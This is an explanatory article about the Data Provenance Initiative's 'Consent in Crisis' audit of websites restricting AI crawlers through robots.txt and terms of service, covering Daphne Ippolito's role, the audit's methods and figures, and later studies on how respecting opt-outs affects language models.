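# Daphne Ippolito and the Data Provenance Initiative's "Consent in Crisis" study

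## The study, the group behind it and Ippolito's part

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, audits 14,000 websites whose text is used to train AI models. Its main finding is that, among the largest of these sources, the share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from under 3% in April 2023 to between 20% and 33% a year later.

"Consent in Crisis" has 49 authors, who wrote it as the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that Shayne Longpre led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Daphne Ippolito, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, advised the project and helped to lead the writing. The "commons" in the paper's subtitle, "The Rapid Decline of the AI Data Commons", is the openly accessible web, seen as a shared store of data that companies, academics and archivists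 all use. The paper first came out in July 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From web page to training text

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. A crawler fetches a page, saves it, follows its links and repeats. Search engines have long built their indexes this way. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs its own crawler and gives the results away. It has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and releases a new snapshot roughly every month. Someone who wants to train a model can start from that archive without running a crawler.

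The audit covers three open datasets that different teams built from Common Crawl's archive. C4 uses only the April 2019 snapshot and covers about 16 million web domains. RefinedWeb draws on snapshots from 2008 to February 2023 (33 million domains) and Dolma on those from May 2020 to June 2023 (45 million). About 10 million domains appear in all three. Raw web pages make poor training text, so each team filtered them, removing duplicate and low-quality pages, personal details such as addresses, and some of the illegal or sexually explicit material.

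Nobody can do this by hand at such a scale. *AI and Law*, an explainer series that Ippolito co-wrote (Lee, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), describes a common method. The builders train a small model to tell good text from bad, using passages from trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books as the good examples and passages from the general web as the bad ones. They then run the model on every page and discard those that score poorly. Such a filter reflects its builders' assumptions and can remove text unevenly. The series cites earlier research on the C4 dataset, whose filtering removed a disproportionate amount of text related to certain demographic groups.

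The remaining text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Longpre and colleagues describe the three collections as the main component of most modern general-purpose models, and each has at least 100,000 downloads. They are also about the best available substitute for the collections that companies keep private.

All three datasets are fixed copies of web pages, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 stayed in C4, which was built from pages copied five years earlier. The block doesn't affect models already trained on C4, but it withholds the newspaper's newer text and keeps the newspaper out of future collections whose makers respect the refusal. When "Consent in Crisis" calls a share of C4 "restricted", it means the share that comes from sites that now refuse crawlers.

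### Robots.txt and terms of service

Website owners have two main ways to refuse. The older is robots.txt, formally the Robots Exclusion Protocol. In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Gary Illyes of Google traces it to 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming webmaster Martijn Koster's site. (Longpre and colleagues give the year as 1995.) Koster's idea was a plain text file listing the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Search engines adopted it, and for over 20 years it was an informal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022.

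A site that wants to keep out OpenAI's training crawler needs very little:

```
# No crawling by OpenAI for model training
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment for human readers. The second gives the user agent, which is the name a crawler uses to identify itself. The third marks the whole site as off limits, because every page address on a site begins with a slash. An asterisk in place of "GPTBot" would address all crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot, and a site owner who wants to block both by name has to list both.

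This scheme works only if site owners know the crawlers' names. OpenAI did not publish GPTBot's name until August 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023), so no site could single it out before then. The directives have not changed since, and in 2026 the trade site Search Engine World was still advising owners to use the GPTBot entry to opt out of OpenAI's training.

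Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022) describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization". A server will still hand its pages to a crawler that ignores the file. Longpre and colleagues nonetheless report that all major search engines comply, and they give practical reasons for it. The file keeps crawlers from overloading a server, and it can steer them away from traps, such as an online calendar that endlessly generates new pages. Crawler operators who comply also give site owners less cause to take countermeasures.

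The other way to refuse is through terms of service, the legal conditions for using a website. These are written in ordinary language, so they can express distinctions that robots.txt cannot. For example, the owner of a recipe site might welcome its use in search results and university research, but not want to supply a commercial chatbot. The terms can state this in one sentence. In robots.txt, the owner can only admit or refuse crawlers by name, and it is hard to decide whether to admit CCBot because both the university and the chatbot's maker may rely on Common Crawl's archive.

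Software cannot easily act on a site's terms of service. Most crawlers ignore them, according to Longpre and colleagues, though the terms may still give an owner grounds for legal action afterwards. They argue that a site needs both terms and a robots.txt file, because terms alone do little in practice to deter crawlers and a robots.txt file alone may have no plausible legal force. The audit found that a site's terms and its robots.txt file often do not match.

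### The Data Provenance Initiative

The group is a collective of academic and independent researchers who volunteer their time. It had more than 50 contributors in 15 countries, according to *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web*, a Mozilla Foundation interview with the study's leads. At the time, Longpre was a PhD candidate at the MIT Media Lab, where several other core members also worked. The lab's project page, *Data Provenance for AI*, now lists Longpre as a former student. Longpre said the group "developed organically" among researchers who wanted to document the sources, licences and creators of popular datasets and were surprised that nobody had yet collected this information in a structured way.

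Mozilla's Data Futures Lab funded the Data Provenance Initiative as one of five projects it chose to support in 2024. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Mozilla's Data Futures Lab* (2024), the lab ran from 2021 to 2024 as a testing ground for new ways of looking after data, and no longer operates as a separate initiative. Mozilla cared about the subject too, and introduced its interview by calling the open web a casualty of the struggle over AI training, which is much blunter than the paper's language.

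The group's first large project was a licence audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly curated sets that developers use to teach an already trained model particular tasks. The audit began to circulate in 2023, and Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) published it as *The Data Provenance Initiative* in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was unreliable, with more than two-thirds of licences missing and an error rate of at least 50%.

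The group's earlier audit covered datasets, while *Consent in Crisis* covers the websites they draw on. The maker of a curated dataset can attach a licence to it, but an ordinary web page seldom has one, so an auditor has to infer the owner's wishes from robots.txt and the terms of service. Because both can change from one month to the next, the group had to follow the same sites over a period of years. In the earlier audit, it could largely check each dataset's paperwork as it stood.

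The study's leads told Mozilla that they planned to study more kinds of media next. That work appeared in December 2024 as *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which extended the auditing to speech and video. Ippolito co-wrote *Consent in Crisis* but not this paper or the licensing audit.

### Daphne Ippolito

Ippolito received her PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 and is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. She is also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she has worked on the company's PaLM and Gemma language models. She gives these details in a first-person biography, *Daphne Ippolito*, on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. The interests she lists there include privacy and security in language models and how training data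 relates to what a model can do.

Much of her research concerns memorization, the tendency of a language model to reproduce passages from its training text. Memorization bears on consent because a model that has memorized a writer's work may reproduce it for other people. An older Google Research profile, *Daphne Ippolito*, includes a paper on removing duplicates from training data, one of the filtering steps described above. According to its title, the practice makes language models better. In a later paper, *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues argue that counting only exact copies as memorization is too narrow because it misses subtler forms. They also argue that a safeguard that blocks only word-for-word output gives "a false sense of privacy", a phrase from the paper's title.

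She had also worked with lawyers before the audit. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists her as one of four equal lead contributors, and her co-authors include several legal scholars. She had already written a paper with Longpre, published in 2023, on how the age and make-up of training text affect a model.

Her part in *Consent in Crisis* is on record, because Longpre and colleagues end the paper with a list of who did what. It has 17 headings, and Ippolito appears under three:

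- Senior advisors, of whom there are eight.
- Writing, where she is one of five leads, with Longpre, Jad Kabbara, Robert Mahari and Sara Hooker.
- Annotation and its quality review, the labelling of websites by hand and the checking of those labels. Here she is one of nearly thirty contributors and not a lead.

The headings for the analysis of robots.txt files, the analysis of terms of service, the forecasts and the legal analysis do not include her.

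"Consent in Crisis" tracks the wishes that websites expressed towards five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta). For Google, it covers both the search crawler and the separate name under which sites can refuse AI training. The paper's title page groups its authors by their role in the project and does not give their employers, so Ippolito's post at Google does not appear there. Nothing in the contribution list suggests that she handled the figures on Google.

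Ippolito seems to have made no public statement of her own about the study, or about whether developers need consent to train on web text. The four team leads, Longpre, Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund, answered Mozilla's questions about the study, and Longpre and Mahari presented the findings on The Stack Overflow Podcast.

The closest source for Ippolito's own views is a chapter on training data in *AI and Law*, which she wrote with Katherine Lee and A. Feder Cooper and which appeared a year before the audit. One of its themes is that a web address reveals little about who made something. The three point out that a page's presence on a website does not prove that the site had permission to post it. One party to a private chat can publish the log without asking the other, and a Twitter user once posted an entire film in two-minute clips. They also stress that scraping the web at large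 is a choice, which developers made when they gave up smaller datasets whose origins were clear. The ethics statement of *Consent in Crisis* makes a related point, that website administrators control robots.txt files and terms of service but are often poor proxies for copyright holders. The similarity is weak evidence that Ippolito wrote that passage, because the point is common in the field and four other people led the writing with her.

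Someone who co-signs a paper endorses its findings, and someone who leads the writing has a say in how those findings are worded. Co-authorship does not make each sentence that person's opinion, especially with 49 signatories, who may have settled on wording that none of them would have chosen alone. The paper also contains less opinion than its title might suggest. Longpre and colleagues write that they "do not prescribe legal or ethical answers", and they leave it to developers, legislators and readers to decide whether anyone must obey a website owner's refusal. They do advocate better ways for website owners to state their wishes. Someone could support this and think either that AI companies should license everything they train on or that they should be free to read whatever is public. The paper does not show where between these two positions Ippolito stands.

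## How the audit worked and what it found

### Two samples of websites

The three datasets draw on tens of millions of websites, too many to examine, so Longpre and colleagues took two samples. The head sample combines the 2,000 websites that supplied the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 in total because the lists overlap. For the second sample, they drew 10,000 websites at random from the roughly ten million that appear in all three datasets. This random sample probably over-represents popular and well-written sites, because every site in it passed three teams' filters.

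News sites and magazines make up half of the top 2,000 sites but only 5% of the random sites, most of which belong to organisations or individuals. About a quarter of the top sites have a paywall, compared with fewer than 2% of the random ones. Just over half of the top sites carry advertising, compared with 5% of the random ones.

These descriptions come from fourteen hired workers who visited and labelled every site in the head sample and 2,000 of the random sites. They recorded each site's purpose, paywalls, advertising and types of media, and found the pages with its legal terms. They earned $24 to $36 an hour, and the team reviewed their work after every 100 to 200 labels.

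### Eight years of robots.txt files and terms

The team tracked site owners' wishes over time by collecting monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The copies came from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages.

The archive has gaps, especially for less popular sites, and the team left out any site it could not retrieve. Some archived copies are also incomplete because the site's robots.txt file kept the archive's crawler away from certain pages. The audit may therefore miss some of the site owners who most dislike crawlers.

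Software then placed each robots.txt file on a scale, separately for each organisation's crawler:

1. The site has no robots.txt file.
2. The file lets the crawler go anywhere.
3. The file only offers a sitemap, a list of the site's pages that helps crawlers find them.
4. The file also asks the crawler to slow down.
5. The file closes off search-result pages and similar addresses.
6. The file closes off particular folders.
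7. The file closes the whole site.

The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify each terms of service document by whether it forbids competing services or redistribution, whether it allows commercial use, and whether it forbids crawling, AI use or both. They also required the model to quote the passages that supported each classification.

To test the model, the researchers read the terms of 100 websites for each question and compared their own answers with GPT-4o's. Its precision and recall (the share of its answers that were right, and the share of the right answers it found) were 0.92 for competing services, 0.85 for commercial use and 0.89 for crawling and AI. These scores may overstate its accuracy because all the test sites came from the random sample, while the head sample contains far more news publishers, whose terms are likely to be longer and more complex. The team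 also revised its instructions to the model until it scored at least 85% against the hand-checked answers, and models usually do somewhat worse on documents not used in such tuning.

### What counts as a restricted token

The audit's main measure for robots.txt is the share of tokens from sites in the most restrictive category on the scale. All of a site's tokens count as restricted if its robots.txt file fully blocks at least one of the organisations on the audit's list: the five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

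Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 tokens from three websites. Site A supplies 600 and blocks only GPTBot. Site B supplies 300 and blocks no crawlers. Site C supplies 100 and closes some of its folders to every crawler. Only Site A's tokens count as restricted, so the measure is 60%. But Google's crawler may still visit all of A and B, which supply 900 of the 1,000 tokens, and the open parts of C.

The headline figure therefore overstates what any one developer loses. It also leaves out partial blocks like site C's, which can keep a crawler from a lot of text.

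### A year of blocking

In mid-2023, about 1% of all tokens in the three datasets were restricted in this sense. By April 2024, the share was between 5% and 7%, depending on the dataset. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites in that sample changed most, with the restricted share of their tokens rising from 3% to nearly 45%.

Some published accounts mix up these figures. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a widely read annual survey of the field, reports a rise from 5–7% to 20–33%, but both ranges are for the same month. The first covers the whole datasets and the second covers the head sample. *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reports that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had blocked AI crawlers, but the 5% is a share of tokens. The share of websites and the share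 of tokens differ because a large newspaper's website may supply thousands of times as many tokens as a village choir's.

The sharp rise began just after OpenAI published the name GPTBot and Google published Google-Extended, its opt-out name for AI. Most sites that moved to a full block already had some restrictions, such as closed folders.

The timing suggests that owners were reacting to AI, though some of the rise may reflect older objections from owners who could not single out OpenAI's crawler until they knew its name, GPTBot. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that sites without restrictions had consented.

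### Three percentages for C4

The paper's abstract gives three figures for how much of C4 is restricted. Sites that fully block crawlers through robots.txt supply about 5% of all the tokens in C4, and about 28% of the tokens from its 2,000 largest sources. Terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of the whole dataset. The three figures are not a sequence, and the 45% can't be added to either of the others because many sites restrict crawlers in both ways.

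The terms figure is also much less certain. The team counted the largest sites directly and used the random sample to estimate the rest. Their estimates for the whole datasets, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Dataset | Restricted by robots.txt | Restricted by terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 5.0% ± 1.5 | 43.2% ± 15.2 |
| RefinedWeb | 6.6% ± 2.3 | 52.8% ± 30.3 |
| Dolma | 5.6% ± 1.9 | 52.3% ± 15.4 |

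The true share of C4 under restrictive terms could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 58%. For RefinedWeb, the range is about 23% to 83%, which is too wide to be very informative. The robots.txt estimates have much narrower ranges, and even their lower ends are well above the mid-2023 level of 1%.

Most of the restrictive terms do not mention AI. Among C4's largest sources, terms that forbid crawling without mentioning AI cover about 56% of tokens, while terms that forbid AI use by name cover about 4%. The audit found such AI clauses spreading only in 2024. Restrictions on crawling in terms grew by between 26% and 53% over the final year, relative to their earlier level, but they were already common. The 45% therefore mainly measures how many owners forbid automated copying in general, and is a poor guide to how many have reacted to AI.

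### Who gets blocked

Sites block OpenAI far more than any other developer. The table shows, for each organisation, the share of tokens in C4's head sample that come from sites fully blocking it in April 2024, and the main names site owners use to block it.

| Organisation | User agents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | 13.3% |
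| Google, for AI | Google-Extended | 9.8% |
| Cohere | cohere-ai | 4.9% |
| Meta | FacebookBot | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | ia_archiver | 3.2% |
| Google Search | Googlebot | 1.0% |

The abstract's 28% is close to the actual loss for OpenAI, but it is nearly three times the actual loss for Google's AI models and nearly seven times that for Meta's.

Anthropic's tie with Common Crawl at 13.3% is probably not a coincidence. In all the robots.txt files the team analysed, ClaudeBot appeared only 45 times and CCBot about 5,000 times. Anthropic's policy at the time was to treat a block on CCBot as a block on its own crawler too, and the audit seems to have counted it that way. If so, most of the website owners counted as blocking Anthropic had never named it.

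According to Google's documentation for site owners, Google does not identify itself as Google-Extended when it requests a page, so an owner who blocks Google-Extended will still see Google's ordinary crawlers arrive. The block governs what Google may do with the text afterwards, whereas a block on GPTBot asks OpenAI's crawler to stay away. The gap between Google's two rows, 9.8% and 1.0%, shows how many owners want to appear in Google's search results but don't want their text to train its AI.

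Longpre and colleagues think that Cohere and Meta face so few blocks because most site owners have not heard of these companies' crawlers or cannot keep their robots.txt files up to date. The data fit this explanation. When a site blocked at least one other organisation on the list, it also blocked OpenAI in 91.5% of cases but Meta in only 52.2%. Longpre told 404 Media that owners "can't go through hundreds, sometimes thousands of crawlers", so less famous companies escape notice. Some of the differences are deliberate, though. Reddit, according to the same article, admits companies that have paid for its content and blocks others. A robots.txt file looks the same in both cases, so the audit cannot show whether an owner chose to let a crawler in or simply overlooked it.

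### Blocking the wrong Anthropic crawler

Some website owners tried to block Anthropic but used the wrong name. The audit found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documented. The researchers could not determine where the two names came from. Longpre and colleagues wrote in the July 2024 preprint that Anthropic reported "no ownership" of them, and in the final version that the company reported no use of them.

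Anthropic gave a different account in 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024). It said that both names had belonged to its older crawlers, which it had since retired. The operator of Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, had seen Claude-Web visit a test site as recently as 12 July 2024. Reuters and the magazine publisher Condé Nast were among those blocking the old names but not the new one. Several developers told 404 Media that site owners copy lists of crawlers from one another without checking them, which would explain how outdated names spread.

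On 30 July, after the article appeared, Anthropic added that it had set ClaudeBot to obey blocks on either old name. If that is right, these owners' blocks eventually worked, but only because Anthropic chose to apply them to ClaudeBot. Anthropic's current instructions for site owners list three robots and do not mention the old names, so it is unclear whether ClaudeBot still obeys those blocks.

### Conflicts between robots.txt and terms

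A wrong name is a mistake inside one file. Conflicts between a site's robots.txt file and its terms are far more common. Longpre and colleagues compared the two for C4's head sample, and their categories, grouped more broadly, give these shares of tokens:

| robots.txt | Terms forbid crawling | Other terms, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Partial restrictions | 13.3% | 22.8% |
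| No restrictions | 35.1% | 8.0% |

Terms that forbid crawling cover about 60% of the tokens. Less than a fifth of that text comes from sites that also block crawlers fully in robots.txt, and more than half comes from sites whose robots.txt restricts nothing. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would collect all the text from this second group without violating any instruction it can parse.

The paper's text describes the 35.1% differently, as websites that have anti-crawling terms "but have no robots.txt file". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper reports elsewhere that nearly every site in this sample had such a file by 2024. The 35.1% is the sum of two cells in a row labelled "None", meaning no restrictions, so these sites most likely have a robots.txt file that allows AI crawlers. The figure is also a share of tokens, and the share of websites could be quite different.

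The corrected reading makes the conflict more puzzling, because these owners had a way to refuse and did not use it. Some may not have gotten around to it. Others may want search engines to visit and have never listed the AI crawlers they would rather keep out. Their lawyers may also have written the terms without consulting whoever maintains the robots.txt file.

There are conflicts in the other direction too. About 20% of the tokens come from sites that fully or partly restrict crawlers in robots.txt but have no matching restriction in their terms. Another 7% come from sites whose terms allow non-commercial use but whose robots.txt restricts crawlers. A university researcher could have permission under such a site's terms and still be restricted by its robots.txt, probably because the owner was trying to stop companies.

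The full blocks in this comparison add up to about 21% of tokens, but the abstract gives 28% for the same group of sites, so the two calculations must treat some sites or crawlers differently. The gap is too small to change the main result that most anti-crawling terms are not accompanied by a full block.

### The forecast for April 2025

The team also projected the trends one year ahead using SARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its past values and any seasonal pattern. They predicted that by April 2025 the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt files would rise by 2 to 4 percentage points across all tokens and by 7 to 11 points in the head sample, bringing the head sample's share to between 27% and 44%. They expected the share restricted by terms of service to rise by 6 to 10 points across all tokens.

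This method works best when past trends continue, but most of the rise had happened in under a year, after two companies published new names that websites could block. No one could have predicted it from the earlier data. Longpre and colleagues warn that their forecast assumes no major outside events, which they call "a very strong assumption" given the lawsuits then under way and the chance that AI companies would change their practices.

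## How much the withheld text matters to AI models

Longpre and colleagues warn that if AI developers respect websites' refusals, training data will shrink, grow older and lose much of its news and forum text. The amount of data matters because language models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them on more text, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Longpre and colleagues expect refusals to "severely hamper" further growth in the amount of training text.

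The lost text would come disproportionately from the top sites. In April 2024, 26.5% of the top 2,000 sites fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. News sites and forums are far more common among the top sites, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt will collect a smaller share of news articles and discussions, and a larger share of shop and company pages. The news already in developers' collections will also go out of date, because newspapers that refuse crawlers won't add new articles.

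### The cost of older and smaller collections

Longpre and Ippolito had studied these effects before the audit. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models on collections that differed in age, filtering or sources. Ippolito, then at Google Research, is the paper's last author. The models were tiny by today's standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each.

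To measure the effect of the data's age, the team built versions of C4 from pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained one model on each. They tested the models on five tasks that used news, tweets and scientific papers with known dates. Before each test they finetuned the model, training it further on examples of the task from a single year.

Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the original training text and the test material, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the two news tasks. Finetuning on examples from the same year as the test material did not remove the loss. Scores fell whether the test material was older or newer than the training text, but they fell faster when it was newer, as it would be for a developer without access to recent news.

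At this rate, training on a collection five years out of date would lower a model's score by about two points. The real loss is probably smaller, because the experiment aged the whole collection, whereas refusals age only the text of the sites that refuse. A developer shut out of this year's newspapers can still collect this year's blogs. Many chatbots can also fetch current pages while answering a question, which makes up for some of what they did not learn in training.

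The paper's results on dataset size give less support to the audit's warning, because the effect of removing text depended on which text was removed. The team scored every document in C4 with a quality filter like those that dataset builders use. When they removed the 27% of text with the lowest scores, the model's performance on question-answering tests rose by 1.2%. When they instead removed a similar amount of the highest-scoring text, performance fell by 3.1%.

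A second set of experiments used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Removing its books, about 7% of the text, lowered performance by 2.7%, while removing its academic papers, about 13%, made almost no difference. Losing even a small share of tokens could therefore hurt performance if the sites that refuse crawlers resemble the books, but a larger loss would make little difference, at least on these tests, if they resemble the papers.

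### Blocking after the audit

The size of the loss also depends on how far refusals spread after April 2024, when the audit's data end. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand and 34.2% in a separate list of 3,668 news outlets. Only 4% of shopping sites blocked it.

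Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used robots.txt files saved by Common Crawl to trace how blocking had changed since January 2023. Blocks on GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced the crawler's name that summer, and blocks on other AI crawlers grew until the end of the period. Blocks on Google's search crawler stayed level, so site owners were not turning against crawlers in general.

The difference between the 10.6% and the audit's 20–33% does not show that blocking fell, because the first is a share of sites and the second is a share of tokens, many of which can come from a few large newspapers. The audit also counted a site as restricted if it blocked any of several organisations, while the 10.6% covers GPTBot alone. The two shares of top sites, 26.5% in the audit and 25.2% here, are not directly comparable either, because the audit ranked sites by how much text they supply and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti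 ranked them by visits.

Refusals were still rare on ordinary websites in October 2026. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian or German addresses and found that 1.3% opted out of AI training. The share ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Opting out was again much more common among popular sites, at 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000.

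Most of the Czech opt-outs come from the e-commerce platform Shoptet, which began adding an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files by default in late summer 2026. Without that default, the Czech share would be 0.8%. One company's decision can multiply a country's opt-outs within weeks, but thousands of small online shops probably supply little text that model builders would miss.

Lawenda's figures are probably too low. He took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the full Slovak registry, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list. Robots.txt files also don't show the blocks that network companies such as Cloudflare enforce for sites.

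Website owners have a commercial reason to treat AI crawlers differently from search crawlers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 on how many pages each company's crawler fetched for every visitor the company sent back. The figure was about 14 pages for Google's search crawler, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Over the following months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

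### Training models without the refused text

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of refusals. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for educational value, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt files refused any of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, roughly what the audit had forecast, though the dataset was different and the list of crawlers was longer.

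The team trained one model on each version and compared their scores. They call the difference the data compliance gap:

data compliance gap = score with all data − score with permitted data

A positive gap means that respecting refusals makes a model worse. Fan and colleagues also trained a third model to see what would happen if the rest of the news industry opted out. For this model they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4% of the tokens. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

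| Training text | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 42.5 | – |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | −0.3 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | −0.1 |

By this measure, respecting refusals did not reduce performance. The second model's slight advantage means little because it depends on a single test. On Winogrande, where the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence, the second model scored 57.5 and the first 52.2. Without that test, the averages become 41.1 and 41.4, a gap of +0.3.

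The Winogrande scores also point to a weakness in the comparison. Each Winogrande question has two choices, so guessing would earn 50, and the first model had barely learned the task. On a five-choice test of common sense, where guessing earns 20, all three models scored between 20 and 21. When every model scores about as well as guessing would, a test cannot show what one of them failed to learn.

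All three models also trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the mix of text changes, but it does not test what happens when a developer runs short of text, which is the subject of the audit's warning about scaling laws.

On more specialised tests, however, the model trained without opted-out sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites supply much of the tabular material, and that newspaper articles may help a model to recognise falsehoods. Both kinds of publisher often refuse crawlers.

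The gap was clearest in medicine. The team took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from medical sites that had opted out. With that text, its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. In a much shorter training run, only the second score improved.

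Adding back the refused news text had no comparable effect, but it amounted to only about 1 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for medicine. FineWeb-Edu may also have contained relatively little news to begin with, since its makers were looking for educational pages.

Fan and colleagues think that republished articles explain why the loss of news mattered so little. They searched both versions of the collection for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word parts with *The New York Times*. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, because blogs and other sites that did not refuse crawlers had copied the articles. A newspaper's refusal therefore hurts the developer less than it seems to, and also protects the newspaper less.

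Models trained without the opted-out sites reproduced slightly shorter passages from the newspaper word for word than models trained with them. They also answered slightly fewer questions about its articles correctly, 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

Larger models could show larger gaps. Fan and colleagues caution that a model of this size has little room for detailed facts, so it may gain little from text that a larger one would learn from. The experiments on the age of data give this concern some support. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found an average loss of 0.08 points a year in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.4 points in the one with 1.5 billion.

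### Apertus

Apertus, a family of models from a group of Swiss universities and research institutes, shows that developers can respect refusals at a much larger scale. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers applied refusals retroactively. They selected the million English-language websites that supplied the most text, along with the top million in other languages, and collected these sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers, they removed its text from every crawl since 2013. When they could not obtain a file, they kept the text.

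This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. On multilingual tests, the finished models came close to the best fully open models of the time, meaning those whose makers publish the training data and code.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues showed that a developer can build a competent large model without the refused text. They did not train a second model with that text included, so nobody knows Apertus's data compliance gap, which is how much better it would have been with the text. A company competing for the top position might care about a difference that a public research project could accept.

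### Which news sites leave

Sites that block crawlers differ from those that allow them, and average scores may not reflect the difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Among outlets it rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

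*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar divide. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites kept adding restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites hardly changed theirs.

The same pattern may already be visible in training data. FineWeb-Edu comes from a larger collection, FineWeb, whose makers add releases as Common Crawl publishes new snapshots. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

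Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this fall. It may have begun before mid-2023 for other reasons, since sites had few AI crawlers to block by name until then. FineWeb also depends on Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rather than GPTBot, although many sites block both. Both shares are tiny, so even a large relative fall involves very little text.

The educational quality of FineWeb did not fall over the same period. On average, 8.3% of its text was good enough for FineWeb-Edu before 2022, and 9.7% has been since. This is reassuring about textbooks and explainers, but less so about news. The software scores pages on how useful they are for teaching and does not check whether they are true.

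Benchmark averages have a similar limitation. Most of the ten tests behind Fan and colleagues' averages cover school science, common sense and sentence completion. Thousands of websites explain photosynthesis, so a model can lose many of them and still answer correctly. Few sites carry the original reporting on a local corruption case, and none of the ten tests covers it. The tests also don't measure whether a model favours one party's account of events. The model without the refused text did worse on the test with deceptive claims, which comes closer to measuring this kind of harm.

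The experiment that removed 1,158 news publishers also leaves open how much the withheld text matters, because it took out a broad list of outlets together. In practice, careful outlets are withholding their text while many careless ones are not. A model trained without news might only know less about current events, but one that learns mainly from unreliable outlets could pick up their errors. Nobody has yet published a test of the second case at the scale of a commercial model.

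### What people ask chatbots for

The audit also compares what is in the training data with what people use chatbots for. Longpre and colleagues drew on WildChat, a public set of one million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They read 100 conversations to develop categories, then had GPT-4o sort 1,000 others. News sites supply nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's head sample, but fewer than 1% of the requests concerned news or current affairs. More than 30% asked for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poems, and 12% involved sexual role-play.

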